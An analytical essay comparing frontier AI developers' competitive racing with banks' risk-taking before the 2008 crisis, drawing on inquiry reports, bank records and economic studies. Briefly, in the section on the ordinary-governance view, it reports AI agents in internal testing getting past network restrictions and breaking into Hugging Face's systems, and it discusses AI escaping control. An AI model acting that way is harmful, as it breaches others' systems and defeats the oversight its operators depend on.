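# The 2008 financial crisis as an analogy for AI developers racing past their own risk controls

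## The crisis in brief and the comparison drawn with AI

The 2008 financial crisis was a collapse of credit that began with bad home loans in the United States, spread through banks in many countries and caused a deep recession. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a panel that the US Congress created to explain the crisis, described it as the greatest since the Great Depression. Several writers on artificial intelligence now use it as a warning, arguing that frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, compete today as banks did before 2008, that outsiders cannot easily see how dangerous their products are, and that the officials in charge know much less than the companies do.

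### How the crisis unfolded

American house prices climbed for about a decade and peaked in 2006. Interest rates were low, and lenders made more and more subprime mortgages, or home loans to people with weak credit records. Many of these loans made sense only while prices kept rising, because a borrower who fell behind could sell the house or borrow again against its higher value. Some loans let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt grew.

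A bank that keeps a loan has good reason to care whether the borrower repays. Securitisation, which means pooling loans and selling investors claims on the pool's payments, weakened that reason. Banks cut each pool into slices called tranches, which bore losses in a set order. If a $100 million pool of mortgages is cut into slices of $5 million, $15 million and $80 million, the owners of the $5 million slice lose money first, and the owners of the $80 million slice lose nothing until losses pass $20 million. The top slice therefore looked very safe. The middle slices were harder to sell, so banks gathered them from many pools and sliced them again, creating securities called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). Some CDOs, known as synthetic CDOs, contained bets on mortgage securities instead of the securities themselves, so one bad loan could cause losses several times over.

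Few buyers read the loan files. Most looked instead at the grade from a credit rating agency, a firm such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's that judges how likely a borrower is to repay. The bank selling the security chose the agency and paid its fee, an arrangement called issuer-pays.

Banks also held large amounts of these securities, bought mostly with borrowed money. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners, and it absorbs losses first. A capital requirement is the minimum share of its assets that a bank must fund this way. If a bank has $1 of capital for every $40 of assets, a 2.5 percent fall in the value of its assets leaves the owners with nothing. The Commission called the capital of the five big US investment banks "extraordinarily thin". Much of their borrowing was overnight, so a firm like Bear Stearns had to persuade its lenders to renew it each morning.

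Several public bodies oversaw all this. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervised the parent companies of banks and could set standards for mortgage lending. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated securities markets and the big investment banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervised banks with a national charter, and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised savings banks, which specialised in mortgages. In the United Kingdom, one agency, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), covered banks, insurers and markets.

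When house prices fell, defaults rose, and by spring 2007 subprime lenders were failing. In June two Bear Stearns hedge funds full of mortgage securities collapsed. The Commission found that Federal Reserve officials discussed the case and thought the funds "relatively unique", although many other funds held the same kind of asset. That summer the Federal Reserve's chairman and the Treasury secretary both assured the public that the trouble would stay contained. In August the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value what they held. In September savers queued outside Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, to take their money out.

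That was a run, in which lenders or depositors all demand their money at once because each fears being last. Most of the runs of 2008 had no queues, because they involved professional lenders who declined to renew overnight loans. Bear Stearns suffered such a run in March 2008, days after the SEC's chairman had expressed comfort about the investment banks' capital, and the Federal Reserve helped finance its sale to JPMorgan Chase. In early September the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that guaranteed much of the mortgage market. On 15 September Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, filed for bankruptcy after officials failed to find a buyer. The next day the Federal Reserve lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG, which had promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage securities and could not pay.

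Credit markets then seized up, and central banks acted as lenders of last resort on an unprecedented scale, lending to banks when nobody else would. In October Congress authorised a $700 billion rescue fund, and the Treasury used much of it to buy shares in banks. The Commission judged that saving Bear Stearns, letting Lehman fail and then saving AIG made the panic worse, since nobody could tell who would be next. By the time it reported, in January 2011, about four million American families had lost their homes to foreclosure. It called the crisis avoidable. It also laid much of the blame on federal authorities, according to Rooney's CNNMoney report *Financial crisis was avoidable* (2011). Some members disagreed, and the Commission published their dissents with its conclusions.

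### Who draws the comparison with AI

Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, gave a plain version of the comparison in March on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026). When his host suggested that governments would rescue failing AI companies with more debt, Harris replied that this was very much like the banks. In 2006, he said, each bank sold high-risk instruments because it would otherwise lose to rivals that did. All of them relied on ratings that overstated safety, and the government paid for the rescue because it needed the banks. Harris said AI companies now race in the same way while society carries the risk.

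Harris wants to persuade a general audience that another course is possible, through customer boycotts and limits agreed between countries, and he chose the analogy because he thinks everybody will understand it. That makes it suitable for a campaigner, but it is weak evidence because he takes the banking story as settled and treats two harms as one. The first is AI systems escaping control, and the second is a depression that follows when AI takes people's jobs.

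Paech, a scholar of financial law at the London School of Economics, makes a similar comparison but focuses on regulators more than on racing firms. His *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* (July 2026) calls the attempts to regulate AI and the big online platforms "a rerun" of the years before 2008. Before the crisis, he writes, some $60 trillion of bank-like business sat in a "shadow banking" sector almost entirely outside supervisors' view, and a regulator cannot act on a risk that it cannot see. Supervisors of algorithms face the same problem, since companies disclose how their systems work partially, late or never. He also notes that the OECD and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, have both named AI as a possible source of system-wide risk inside finance, partly because institutions that use the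 same models tend to buy and sell at the same moment. Paech wants governments to spend on oversight as they did after 2008, and he treats the reforms of that period as the closest guide they have.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) presents bank supervision as a plain success. They want an independent supervisor inside each AI laboratory with the authority to stop certain actions, such as starting a very large training run. They argue that banks show this can work, because a bank cannot stop paying a supervisor it dislikes, and the supervisor can escalate from questions to orders and ultimately has real power to act. Under a century of such supervision, they write, banks "became institutions that people trust with their money." That is too generous as history, since the same century includes the 2008 crisis. Their own warning case is Credit Suisse, the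 Swiss bank that collapsed over a weekend in 2023 although its supervisor had broad powers and had voiced concerns for years.

### Four claims and two differences

These writers draw on different parts of the banking story. The comparison consists of four claims about finance, each of which has a counterpart in AI and could be wrong.

1. Competition overrode the firms' own risk staff. On this account the people paid to measure risk objected, and executives went ahead because a rival would otherwise take the business. The AI counterpart is a developer that cuts testing short, or loosens its safety framework (its published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards), because a competitor is about to release something. The claim fails if the records show that executives and risk staff shared an honest and mistaken belief that house prices would hold.

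2. The products hid their risk. Layers of slicing and a high rating stood between the investor and the loans. With AI, even the developer cannot fully inspect what it has built, and the nearest thing to a rating is the capability evaluation, a test of whether a system can do something dangerous or reach a set level of skill. The Commission's own wording shows how much this claim needs sorting out. It found that institutions traded mortgage securities that they "never examined, did not care to examine, or knew to be defective". Somebody who knows that a security is defective has not been fooled by its complexity.

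3. Regulators relied on the firms' models. Supervisors let large banks use internal models, the banks' own statistical estimates of their risk, to work out how much capital they needed. Governments today likewise learn much of what they know about frontier systems from tests that the developers design and run. If banks that used their own models turned out no weaker than banks under fixed rules, this part of the comparison would lose most of its force.

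4. Established institutions still failed. The overseers had legal authority, trained staff and long experience. The Commission refused to accept that they lacked power: "They had ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it." Against this, one can point to shadow banking, where the authority was missing or split. If the failures sat mostly in such gaps, the lesson is to extend the institutions, and there is less reason to doubt them.

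Some of the claims can be true when others are false. Regulators may have relied on bad models even if no risk manager was ever overruled, and a product can be opaque in a market where no firm is racing its competitors.

People who use the analogy as a warning usually add two differences that make AI look worse. The first is that AI has no bailout. A government could refinance a bankrupt AI company, as Harris's host said, but that would rescue only the company. A central bank can replace missing money because it can create money, but no institution has an equivalent remedy for a stolen weapon design or a system that its operators cannot switch off. The second difference is that recovery from an AI disaster may be impossible. Harris argues that a cure for cancer would do nothing to stop an AI system that has escaped control, while such a system could wipe out the benefit of the cure. Banks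 sometimes make irreversible decisions too, but the economy around them survives to learn from the mistake. Rosenbacke and colleagues quote Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at the developer Anthropic, as putting the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. This is one researcher's judgment, and there is no record of past losses to check it against.

### The view that AI risk is an ordinary governance problem

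The comparison is aimed at the view that AI is a technology like electricity and the internet. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to bring great change over decades, and they think societies can handle its dangers with the tools they already use.

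Narayanan and Kapoor write that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, citing American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. In each case, a firm that skimped on safety pushed the cost onto others, and customers could not easily judge which firms were careful, so careful firms gained nothing. The race ended once regulators made firms bear that cost through inspections, liability or certification. Their recent example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed cautiously and leads on safety, while Cruise deployed more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety caused these outcomes. But the sample is tiny, and these companies worked under authorities that could revoke their licences, whereas frontier AI developers need no licence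 to train a model.

Their case also depends on timing. They argue that risks arise mainly when people use AI, much less when developers improve it, and that use in high-stakes settings spreads slowly because organizations such as hospitals and airlines insist on reliability. They conclude that regulators have time. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they extended this argument to AI that improves its own design, reasoning that the obstacles to deploying it lie outside the system.

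Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge exceptions. Social media companies competed hard and underemphasised safety, and regulators were slow, partly because nobody could firmly attribute the harms to the product. A company might also be so large that its eventual bankruptcy is little consolation, because it could take civilisation down with it; they propose preventing such concentration. They exclude military AI. Mortgage securities look more like social media than like aircraft, because the losses arrived years after the sale, often at firms that had never dealt with a borrower, and people still dispute who caused them.

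Others share the general approach for different reasons. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ali wants rules for the dominant cloud-computing companies modelled on those American states and Congress imposed on railroads when the railroads controlled 90 percent of coal transport. Such rules would address market power but do little about a laboratory that rushes its tests.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) admires the original essay but asks what follows if it is mistaken. He notes that cars changed the world but never turned themselves into fighter jets, whereas AI might build better AI faster than law can adjust. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes six of the essay's theses. These include the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly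 and that people can keep it safe by control alone, without giving it the right aims.

Events have since challenged the idea that danger begins with deployment. Between May and July 2026, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and testing got past network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer was using those agents. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that connecting an agent to live networks is already a kind of use, and that better-defended networks are the remedy they recommend. Even so, regulators would have much less time than decades of slow adoption would give them.

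Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They argue that limits on what AI companies may release have serious drawbacks and gain a few months at most, because open models soon catch up. They would rather build resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and adapt, for example by helping hospitals and power grids find flaws in their own software or by screening orders for synthetic DNA. But they concede that "we are not great at normal policymaking" in the United States, and that governments that fail to build resilience will end up forced into harsher and less effective measures.

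### Why both sides can cite 2008

The crisis enters the argument with that concession, and it supports more than one conclusion. For a critic of the ordinary view, banking is a harder test than meatpacking because the steamboat and garment races ran before serious safety regulation existed. Banks in 2006 were among the most closely supervised companies anywhere, yet the dangerous lending still went ahead.

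A defender can extend the story to the years after the crisis. The US Congress abolished the OTS and the British Parliament abolished the FSA. Regulators made trading in derivatives, the contracts that had brought down AIG, more transparent. Paech contrasts the improvised handling of Bear Stearns and Lehman with the fairly orderly treatment of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when officials followed procedures they had prepared in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor's financial example, the Flash Crash of 2010, follows the same pattern. Share prices plunged within minutes, automated trading probably played a part, and regulators responded with new curbs, including automatic trading halts.

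Both accounts are accurate, but they end at different points. In each of these cases, the repair came after the damage, and it came because governments, courts and markets survived. Whether 2008 is a reason for patience or alarm about AI therefore depends heavily on whether the first serious failures are small enough for people to learn from, as the Hugging Face break-in was. The repair of banking was also incomplete, since Credit Suisse collapsed fifteen years after Lehman even though its supervisor had been raising concerns about it for years.

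## Inquiries and internal documents from the banks

If the banks overrode their risk staff because of competition, their files should contain an objection, a decision to go ahead anyway and some mention of a rival. Investigators have examined the files of several large firms, and the fullest accounts concern Citigroup, Washington Mutual, Lehman Brothers and UBS. People at all four talked about competitors or market share, but they meant quite different things by it.

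### Citigroup

In July 2007, Charles Prince, then chief executive of Citigroup, famously told the Financial Times, "As long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance," and added that Citigroup was still dancing. He was talking about lending to private-equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money, though writers often quote the remark as an admission that the banks saw the danger in mortgages and could not stop. He later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that no single bank could credibly pull out of private-equity lending while the others stayed in. His testimony clearly describes a race, but these were not the loans that did Citigroup the most harm.

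The worst losses came from CDOs. Citigroup held $43 billion of CDO tranches that it considered high quality, and its board did not discuss them until September 2007, months after subprime lenders began to fail, according to The Independent's *Citigroup bosses under fire for role in credit meltdown*. The bank had to write off $30 billion of them. Prince told the Commission that he found it hard to blame the traders, since some $40 billion of top-rated securities at a company with $2 trillion of assets would not normally worry anyone. Worth's *Lessons from the Fall* quotes him as saying that such a holding "would not in any way have excited my attention". The write-off consumed much of the bank's capital, although the holding was only about 2 percent of its assets. On Prince's account, nobody had to overrule a risk officer about the CDOs, because the bank had already accepted the rating as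 evidence that they were safe. His explanation also doesn't depend on competition with other banks.

Richard Bowen, a chief underwriter in another part of the bank, consumer lending, did object. He was responsible for checking whether mortgages met Citigroup's standards. The chronology comes from *Quelle Surprise! More Proof that the FCIC Was a Whitewash* (2013), a post on Naked Capitalism, a finance blog hostile to the Commission. Bowen began warning in early 2006 that the bank was taking on too many bad and fraudulent loans and could face large losses. In November 2007 he wrote to Robert Rubin, a former Treasury secretary and by then one of Citigroup's most senior figures, and demanded an outside investigation. The investigation confirmed that controls over mortgage lending had broken down in 2005.

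Black (2015), in *The Lessons Richard Bowen's FCIC Testimony Should Have Taught the Nation*, calls what Bowen reported a massive fraud in which Citigroup sold bad mortgages, mainly to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Black thinks honest leaders who listened to Bowen could have substantially reduced the fraud behind the crisis, though that is a lot to expect from one bank's loan checks. The Commission thought the allegations serious enough to authorise its chairman to send them to the US Attorney General, in a resolution that Bowen reproduces on his website. His case establishes that a senior employee objected and the bank carried on, but it doesn't establish the executives' motive.

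### Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual was the largest savings bank in the United States, with $300 billion of assets, and its collapse in September 2008 was the biggest bank failure in the country's history. James Vanasek was its chief credit officer and later its chief risk officer until he retired in December 2005. In *Statement of James G. Vanasek*, Vanasek (2010) told senators that during the boom he had urged the chief executive, Kerry Killinger, to take out a full-page newspaper advertisement disowning the industry's loosest practices, such as lending subprime borrowers the entire price of a house. He acknowledged to Killinger that the bank would lose some business to competitors, and Killinger did not take up the idea. Vanasek had also tried repeatedly to cap the share of high-risk loans, but he doubted that such caps achieved much without support from the top.

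*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how Washington Mutual adopted a strategy in 2005 of making risky mortgages for higher profits and selling many of them to shed part of the risk. High-risk loans grew from 19 percent of the bank's new lending in 2003 to 55 percent in 2006, according to HousingWire's *Financial reports blame crisis partly on WaMu's poor lending practices*. The subcommittee found that the bank and its subprime unit, Long Beach, accepted applications without verifying income and steered borrowers towards riskier loans. Washington Mutual paid loan officers for volume and gave them extra for overcharging borrowers.

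In March 2005 Killinger wrote to Vanasek that he had never seen such a high-risk housing market and that it looked like a bubble. The email is one of the strongest pieces of evidence that not everyone at the top sincerely believed in house prices, because Killinger wrote it at the time and had nothing to gain by it. He may still have believed that the bank could sell the loans before prices fell. The Spokesman-Review's *Probe alleges WaMu fraud* reports, based on internal emails, that the bank's executives also learned in 2006 of trouble at Long Beach.

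The subcommittee attributes the strategy to profit. Competition comes up in Vanasek's concession and in the explanations that former staff gave afterwards. HousingWire's *Senate panel says high-risk loans created mortgage time bomb* reports that at the April 2010 hearing they blamed investors' appetite for the loans, competition among lenders and packagers, and regulators who failed to step in. A witness who had helped to run the bank had obvious reasons to mention the regulator's conduct, which is a separate matter.

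### Lehman Brothers

The clearest evidence that managers overrode a limit comes from Lehman. After the bankruptcy, the court appointed a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to examine why the firm had failed and whether there were grounds to sue anyone. His team interviewed more than 250 people and reviewed about 35 million pages of documents. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010) traces the trouble to a change of strategy in 2006. Until then, Lehman had mostly made loans to package and sell, which its officers called the "moving" business. It then added a "storage" business, keeping commercial property, loans to heavily indebted companies and stakes in businesses on its own books. Such assets can earn more, but they are hard to sell in a downturn.

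Lehman had a system to restrain this. Every day staff calculated the firm's "risk appetite", the amount it could expect to lose from market falls, defaults and sudden events while still making a minimal profit, and compared it with a limit. Lehman told the SEC in writing that it could not exceed this limit under any circumstances. In May 2007 it committed to its largest single investment, a share in the purchase of the apartment owner Archstone, though it was clear beforehand that the deal would break the limit. Valukas told Congress in his testimony *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* (2010) that Lehman went over the limit and, instead of reducing its risk, raised the limit. It soon exceeded the new limit too, by an average of $41 million in July 2007 and $670 million in October. At the end of the year managers ended the breach by raising the limit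 again.

Lehman also had a cap on the size of any single deal, but managers stopped applying it in late 2006 because it had caused the firm to lose profitable business. By July 2007 they had committed Lehman to about 30 deals above the cap. The firm also ran stress tests, which estimate the losses in an imagined crash, but left out commercial property and other assets it did not trade. The tests it shared with the SEC showed losses below $4 billion in every case. When staff tried adding the missing assets in 2008, the estimated losses rose to $9.4 billion in one case and $13.4 billion in another.

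Press reports before Lehman's bankruptcy said that the bank had removed Madelyn Antoncic, its chief risk officer, and Michael Gelband, head of its bond division, because they opposed the build-up of assets that it could not easily sell. Valukas quotes an email from September 2008 in which an executive complained of a history of "end arounds" on risk decisions. In 2006 and 2007, Lehman's risk department reported to the head of a business line, although SEC rules required it to be independent.

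Valukas found two beliefs behind the strategy. Lehman's managers thought, as many government officials did, that the subprime trouble would stay in subprime. They also thought they could gain ground while competitors retreated, because this had worked for Lehman in earlier downturns. Lehman pressed on because its rivals were pulling back, which is close to the reverse of what Prince described. The difference matters for pacing in AI, the deliberate slowing of capability growth so that safety work can keep up, because one developer may see another's pause as an opening.

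Valukas did not think the estate could sue managers for exceeding the limits. He concluded that they had made bad decisions in the honest expectation of profit, and that the law leaves such judgments to managers. He was more critical of how they reported the results. Lehman often borrowed cash for a few days by selling securities with a promise to buy them back. If the securities were worth at least 105 percent of the cash, accounting rules let Lehman book the loan as a sale and remove the securities from its balance sheet. Lehman did this with about $50 billion of assets at the end of the second quarter of 2008, which lowered its reported ratio of net assets to capital from 13.9 to 12.1.

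In May 2008 Matthew Lee, a senior vice president at Lehman, wrote to management alleging accounting improprieties. On 12 June he told the auditor, Ernst & Young, about the $50 billion. The auditor met the board's audit committee the next day and did not mention this, although the committee had asked to hear about every allegation Lee made. Lenders and rating agencies therefore assessed Lehman that summer using figures it had arranged for them to see.

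### UBS

UBS wrote down $18.7 billion of subprime holdings in 2007 and another $19 billion in the first three months of 2008, according to the Risk.net article *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. No other leading bank had lost nearly as much by then. Switzerland's banking regulator ordered a report, and in April 2008 UBS gave its shareholders a 50-page summary in which it largely blamed itself. BBC News' *UBS admits errors to shareholders* (2008) reported that the bank's two main admissions were weak risk control and an over-ambitious plan to increase revenue.

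UBS had a weaker risk limit to override than Lehman did, because it had no reliable total of its subprime risk to compare with a ceiling. Swissinfo quotes the bank admitting a "lack of comprehensive subprime risk assessment". UBS was also slow to respond to concerns raised across the industry, and it based bonuses on gross revenue without formally considering whether the earnings would last. The clearest early complaint concerned Dillon Read Capital Management, an in-house fund manager that UBS launched in June 2006. Within six months, people inside the bank were raising problems with the unit's performance, and UBS closed it in May 2007. Those concerns were about one unit's results, well short of a warning about the bank's whole position.

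Unnamed external consultants compared UBS's bond business with those of its main competitors and advised the bank to close the gaps, including the one in subprime securities. The anonymous blog The Recapitulator (2008) mocked UBS for following this advice into a trade that was already crowded. A company trying to catch up, as UBS was, may take more risk than the leader because it buys into the market late and has less experience of the products.

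### What the Commission and its dissenters concluded

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission split along party lines, with the six Democratic appointees signing the main report and the four Republican appointees dissenting. The majority blamed "human action and inaction, not … Mother Nature or computer models gone haywire". It found that leading bankers and officials had ignored warnings and had failed to question, understand and manage the growing risks. The other main causes it identified were weak regulation, poor governance at the banks, heavy borrowing on opaque investments, a government unprepared for the panic, and a breakdown of ethics. It also blamed the collapse of mortgage standards, unregulated derivatives and the rating agencies' failures.

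That list has no separate heading for competition. People who ignore a warning have usually heard it, but those who fail to understand a risk may never have been in a position to overrule anybody. The four companies had both kinds of people, so the majority's sentence is a fair summary of the crisis, but we can't tell from it whether rivalry was the reason.

Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas (2011), in *Dissenting Statement*, praised the Commission's staff but thought that the majority's explanation was too broad. They named ten essential causes:

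- a credit bubble, which foreign savings helped to feed;
- a housing bubble;
- a spread of unusual and risky mortgages;
- failures in credit ratings and securitisation;
- financial firms that concentrated their bets on housing;
- too little capital, combined with too much short-term borrowing;
- the danger that one firm's failure would bring down the firms connected to it;
- a common shock to many firms that had made similar bets;
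- the panic of September 2008;
- the recession that followed from the panic.

These three dissenters noted that housing bubbles had also appeared in European countries with different rules, which weakens explanations that blame only lax American regulators. Their criticism of the banks was less sweeping than the majority's. They wrote that some managers had knowingly bet on rising house prices, and others had paid too little attention to the risk they held.

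Peter Wallison, who dissented alone, named US government housing policy as the decisive cause. He argued that it had led to 27 million subprime and other risky loans, half of all US mortgages, which were bound to default in large numbers when house prices fell. He agreed that lenders had competed, but he thought government policy had made Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and private lenders compete for the same lower-income borrowers. If he is right, the banks were following the government when they lowered their standards, and 2008 is a poor warning about companies that race one another of their own accord.

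### Why some banks cut back

The large banks all competed in much the same markets, so comparing them is more informative than any one bank's admission of fault. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) attempted such a comparison. In November 2007 the group, made up of seven supervisory agencies from five countries, questioned senior managers at eleven of the largest banks and securities firms, which had fared very differently. Some firms had recognised the new risks and reduced them, some had recognised and accepted them, and others had not fully recognised them in time.

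The firms that did badly "typically appeared to have been under pressure" either to expand faster than their controls could handle or to defend a leading market position. In the buyout lending that Prince was talking about, banks had the same information about weakening protections for lenders. Some ignored their own limits, while others made fewer or smaller loans. Several that pulled back when standards slipped avoided serious trouble, although Prince had said that no single bank could credibly do so.

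The supervisors described what the more careful firms had done. At some of them, staff took concerns to top executives as early as the summer of 2006, which gave the firm up to a year to sell or hedge its holdings before doing so became expensive. Managers shared information across departments, so a rise in missed payments in the consumer lending business led them to hold fewer loans for CDOs. They did their own analysis of the loans inside a security instead of trusting the rating agencies. Once the market froze, they sold small amounts of a holding to find out what it would fetch. Some had avoided storing loans for CDOs altogether because they judged that the profit did not justify the extra cash the business might need in a crisis.

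The careless firms could have done most of this too. For example, they wrongly assumed that the safest tranches of CDOs, a new kind of security with a top rating, would fluctuate as little as the bonds of a top-rated company, and they used the history of those bonds to estimate the tranches' risk. These firms had sophisticated ways of assessing credit in their other businesses but did not use them here.

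The supervisors did not identify the independence of risk departments as a problem at the firms they visited, which fits badly with the picture of risk officers overruled by ambitious bosses. At the weaker firms, these departments had less contact with the people who ran the businesses. Some of those firms still exceeded balance-sheet limits freely, as Lehman did, so a risk department could be independent on paper and have no effect.

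The comparison therefore counts against the strongest version of the racing story, in which a bank had no choice. Pressure from rivals was real, but banks under similar pressure made different decisions, and the quality of their information and judgment seems to have mattered a good deal. Competition may still have been harmful, because pressure that a well-run firm can resist may push a badly run one into taking excessive risks, and one such firm may be enough to do the damage. A cautious bank also protected its own money by taking less risk, whereas an AI developer that holds back gains much less if the danger comes from a rival's system.

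The supervisors called the comparison an interim assessment. Their evidence stopped at the end of 2007 and was largely what the firms told them. They did not name the good and bad firms, so nobody can check whether the prudent ones of 2007 were still in business a year later. They reported on 6 March 2008 that all the firms in their sample had been able to find enough cash to keep operating, but Bear Stearns nearly ran out of cash the following week.

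### Whose files, and whose word

The rest of the evidence comes from firms that failed or nearly failed. Valukas had his powers because Lehman was bankrupt, and the Swiss regulator investigated UBS because of its losses. Senate investigators chose Washington Mutual as a "case history", as their chairman put it in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010). To see why this selection matters, suppose that ten banks had all raised their risk limits in 2006 and four of them had collapsed. The files of those four would look damning, but the files of the other six would contain the same decisions, so a raised limit would explain very little about who failed. Valukas wrote that all the major investment banks followed some version of Lehman's high-risk, high-borrowing model. Lehman did stand out in how it hid its borrowing, since by late 2007 its staff believed that none of its peers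 still used the same accounting device.

Executives also have good reasons to blame the market, since "everyone was doing it" makes a decision look unavoidable and helps their case before a committee or a court. Prince's explanation to the Commission and the testimony of Washington Mutual's former staff both fit this pattern. Risk officers, in turn, have an incentive to remember giving a clear warning. Documents from the time, such as Killinger's email and Lehman's records of its daily risk, its risk limit and the date the limit was raised, are therefore better evidence than later testimony. Even Valukas's interviews have weaknesses, because witnesses were not under oath and saw the topics and documents in advance. He chose this method to save time and get fuller cooperation, and he had at least two lawyers at each interview to keep the notes accurate.

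Investigators mostly got these documents after the money was lost, through subpoenas and a bankruptcy court. Getting the same record from a frontier developer, including the limit, the date of each change and the reason for it, would require access while the company was still in business and still racing. Developers' published statements about their own limits, and their behavior since, provide less evidence than Lehman's archive. For the banks, there is also data on loans, house purchases and pay, which covers many people whom no committee called as witnesses.

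## Loan, housing and pay records: competitive pressure or mistaken belief

The claim that competition made lenders take risks they recognised is true only if pressure from rivals lowered lending standards and the people who lowered them knew the danger was growing. Economists have tested the first condition with loan records. For the second, they have looked at what bankers did with their own homes and shares.

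### Did rivals pull standards down?

Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2012), in *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, compared how often lenders turned down mortgage applicants in different parts of the United States. Lenders refused a smaller share of applicants where demand for credit grew faster, and there they gave less weight to the size of the loan relative to income. The pattern held after the economists allowed for rising house prices and securitisation.

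Fast-growing demand isn't the same as rivalry, though. The most direct evidence of a race comes from a 2008 International Monetary Fund working paper, an earlier version of the published article, in which Dell'Ariccia and colleagues found that the arrival of new, large lenders led the banks already in an area to lower their standards. This fits the racing explanation, in which banks change their conduct because a competitor has arrived. The published article mainly emphasizes demand instead. New lenders choose where to open, so they probably went where they expected a boom, and the local banks may have lowered their standards because they expected the same boom. Controlling for past house prices does not control for what people expected of future ones. Refusal rates also can't show whether anyone thought the extra loans were dangerous.

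### The credit score of 620

In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) asked whether lenders checked borrowers less carefully when they could easily sell the loan. That would be moral hazard, taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. To test this, they used a rule of thumb in the subprime market. Loan buyers were much more willing to take a loan if the borrower's credit score, which summarizes their record of repaying debt, was above 620. Borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 are almost identical, so if lenders checked both equally well, their loans should default at nearly the same rate, with the 621 loans defaulting slightly less often.

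Among loans for which borrowers had given little proof of their income, those to borrowers with credit scores just above 620 defaulted more often than those to borrowers just below, the opposite of what the scores would predict. A blog post, *Securitization Means Loss Of Information* (2009), quotes Keys and colleagues' estimate that a doubling of securitisation went with about 20 percent more defaults. If 10 in 100 loans defaulted just below 620, where loans were hard to sell, about 12 in 100 would default just above it. The effect appeared only where a lender's own enquiries could add something to the paperwork, as Keys and colleagues expected if lenders had grown lazy about making them.

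Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, dispute the cause of the 620 credit-score cutoff. They traced it to guidelines for the lenders who make loans, not to the firms that pool them. Checking a borrower costs money and is more worthwhile when the borrower looks risky, so a lender might look harder at everyone below 620 whether or not it plans to sell the loan. Bubb and Kaufman also found cutoffs at which lenders changed their checks although the chance of selling the loan stayed the same. They concluded that comparing loans on either side of a cutoff can't measure how securitisation affected lenders' care.

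Keys and colleagues had already answered an earlier version of this criticism. According to Bubb and Kaufman (2011), they replied that Bubb and Kaufman had wrongly mixed loans sold to private firms with those sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and that buyers applied the 620 rule only to loans with little paperwork. Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, then used wider data, including loans that banks had kept. They again found that securitisation affected lenders' decisions on subprime loans with little paperwork, and that the time it took to sell a loan mattered as well as the share of loans sold.

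The cutoff evidence remains in dispute. Even if Keys and colleagues are right, they have found that lenders took less care when somebody else would bear the loss. A lender with no competitors could have done the same once it had found a buyer, so the finding would not by itself show that lenders were racing.

### What bankers did with their own money

If the people who packaged mortgages knew that a crash was coming, they had good reason to protect themselves. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) used public records to trace the house purchases and sales of 400 mid-level managers on the attendance list of the securitisation industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. The managers included traders and vice presidents at firms such as Wells Fargo, Washington Mutual and Citigroup. The study compared them with 400 share analysts who followed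 large companies outside housebuilding and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. The analysts are the more useful comparison because they worked for similar financial firms and also earned more during the boom.

On average, the managers neither sold their homes nor held off buying more, as they might have if they had foreseen the crash. In 2005 they made about 12 purchases of a second or more expensive home per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. After the economists adjusted for age and for already owning several homes, the gap was about 7 per 100 with the analysts and about 4 with the lawyers, though the gap with the lawyers could be due to chance. The gap with the analysts was wider in Southern California, where the housing bubble was much larger, than in New York.

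Cheng and colleagues also estimated how each person's housing and cash would have performed from 2000 to 2010. The managers' return was 4.5 percentage points lower than the analysts'. Among the managers, those who sold mortgage securities did worse than those who bought them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the sellers knew the securities were bad.

The managers seem to have expected the good years to last. The income they reported when buying a home rose by 37 percent between the early 2000s and the boom, so they may simply have had more money to spend. But they were no more cautious relative to that income than the other groups, and they soon sold many of the homes they had bought in the boom, often after losing their jobs.

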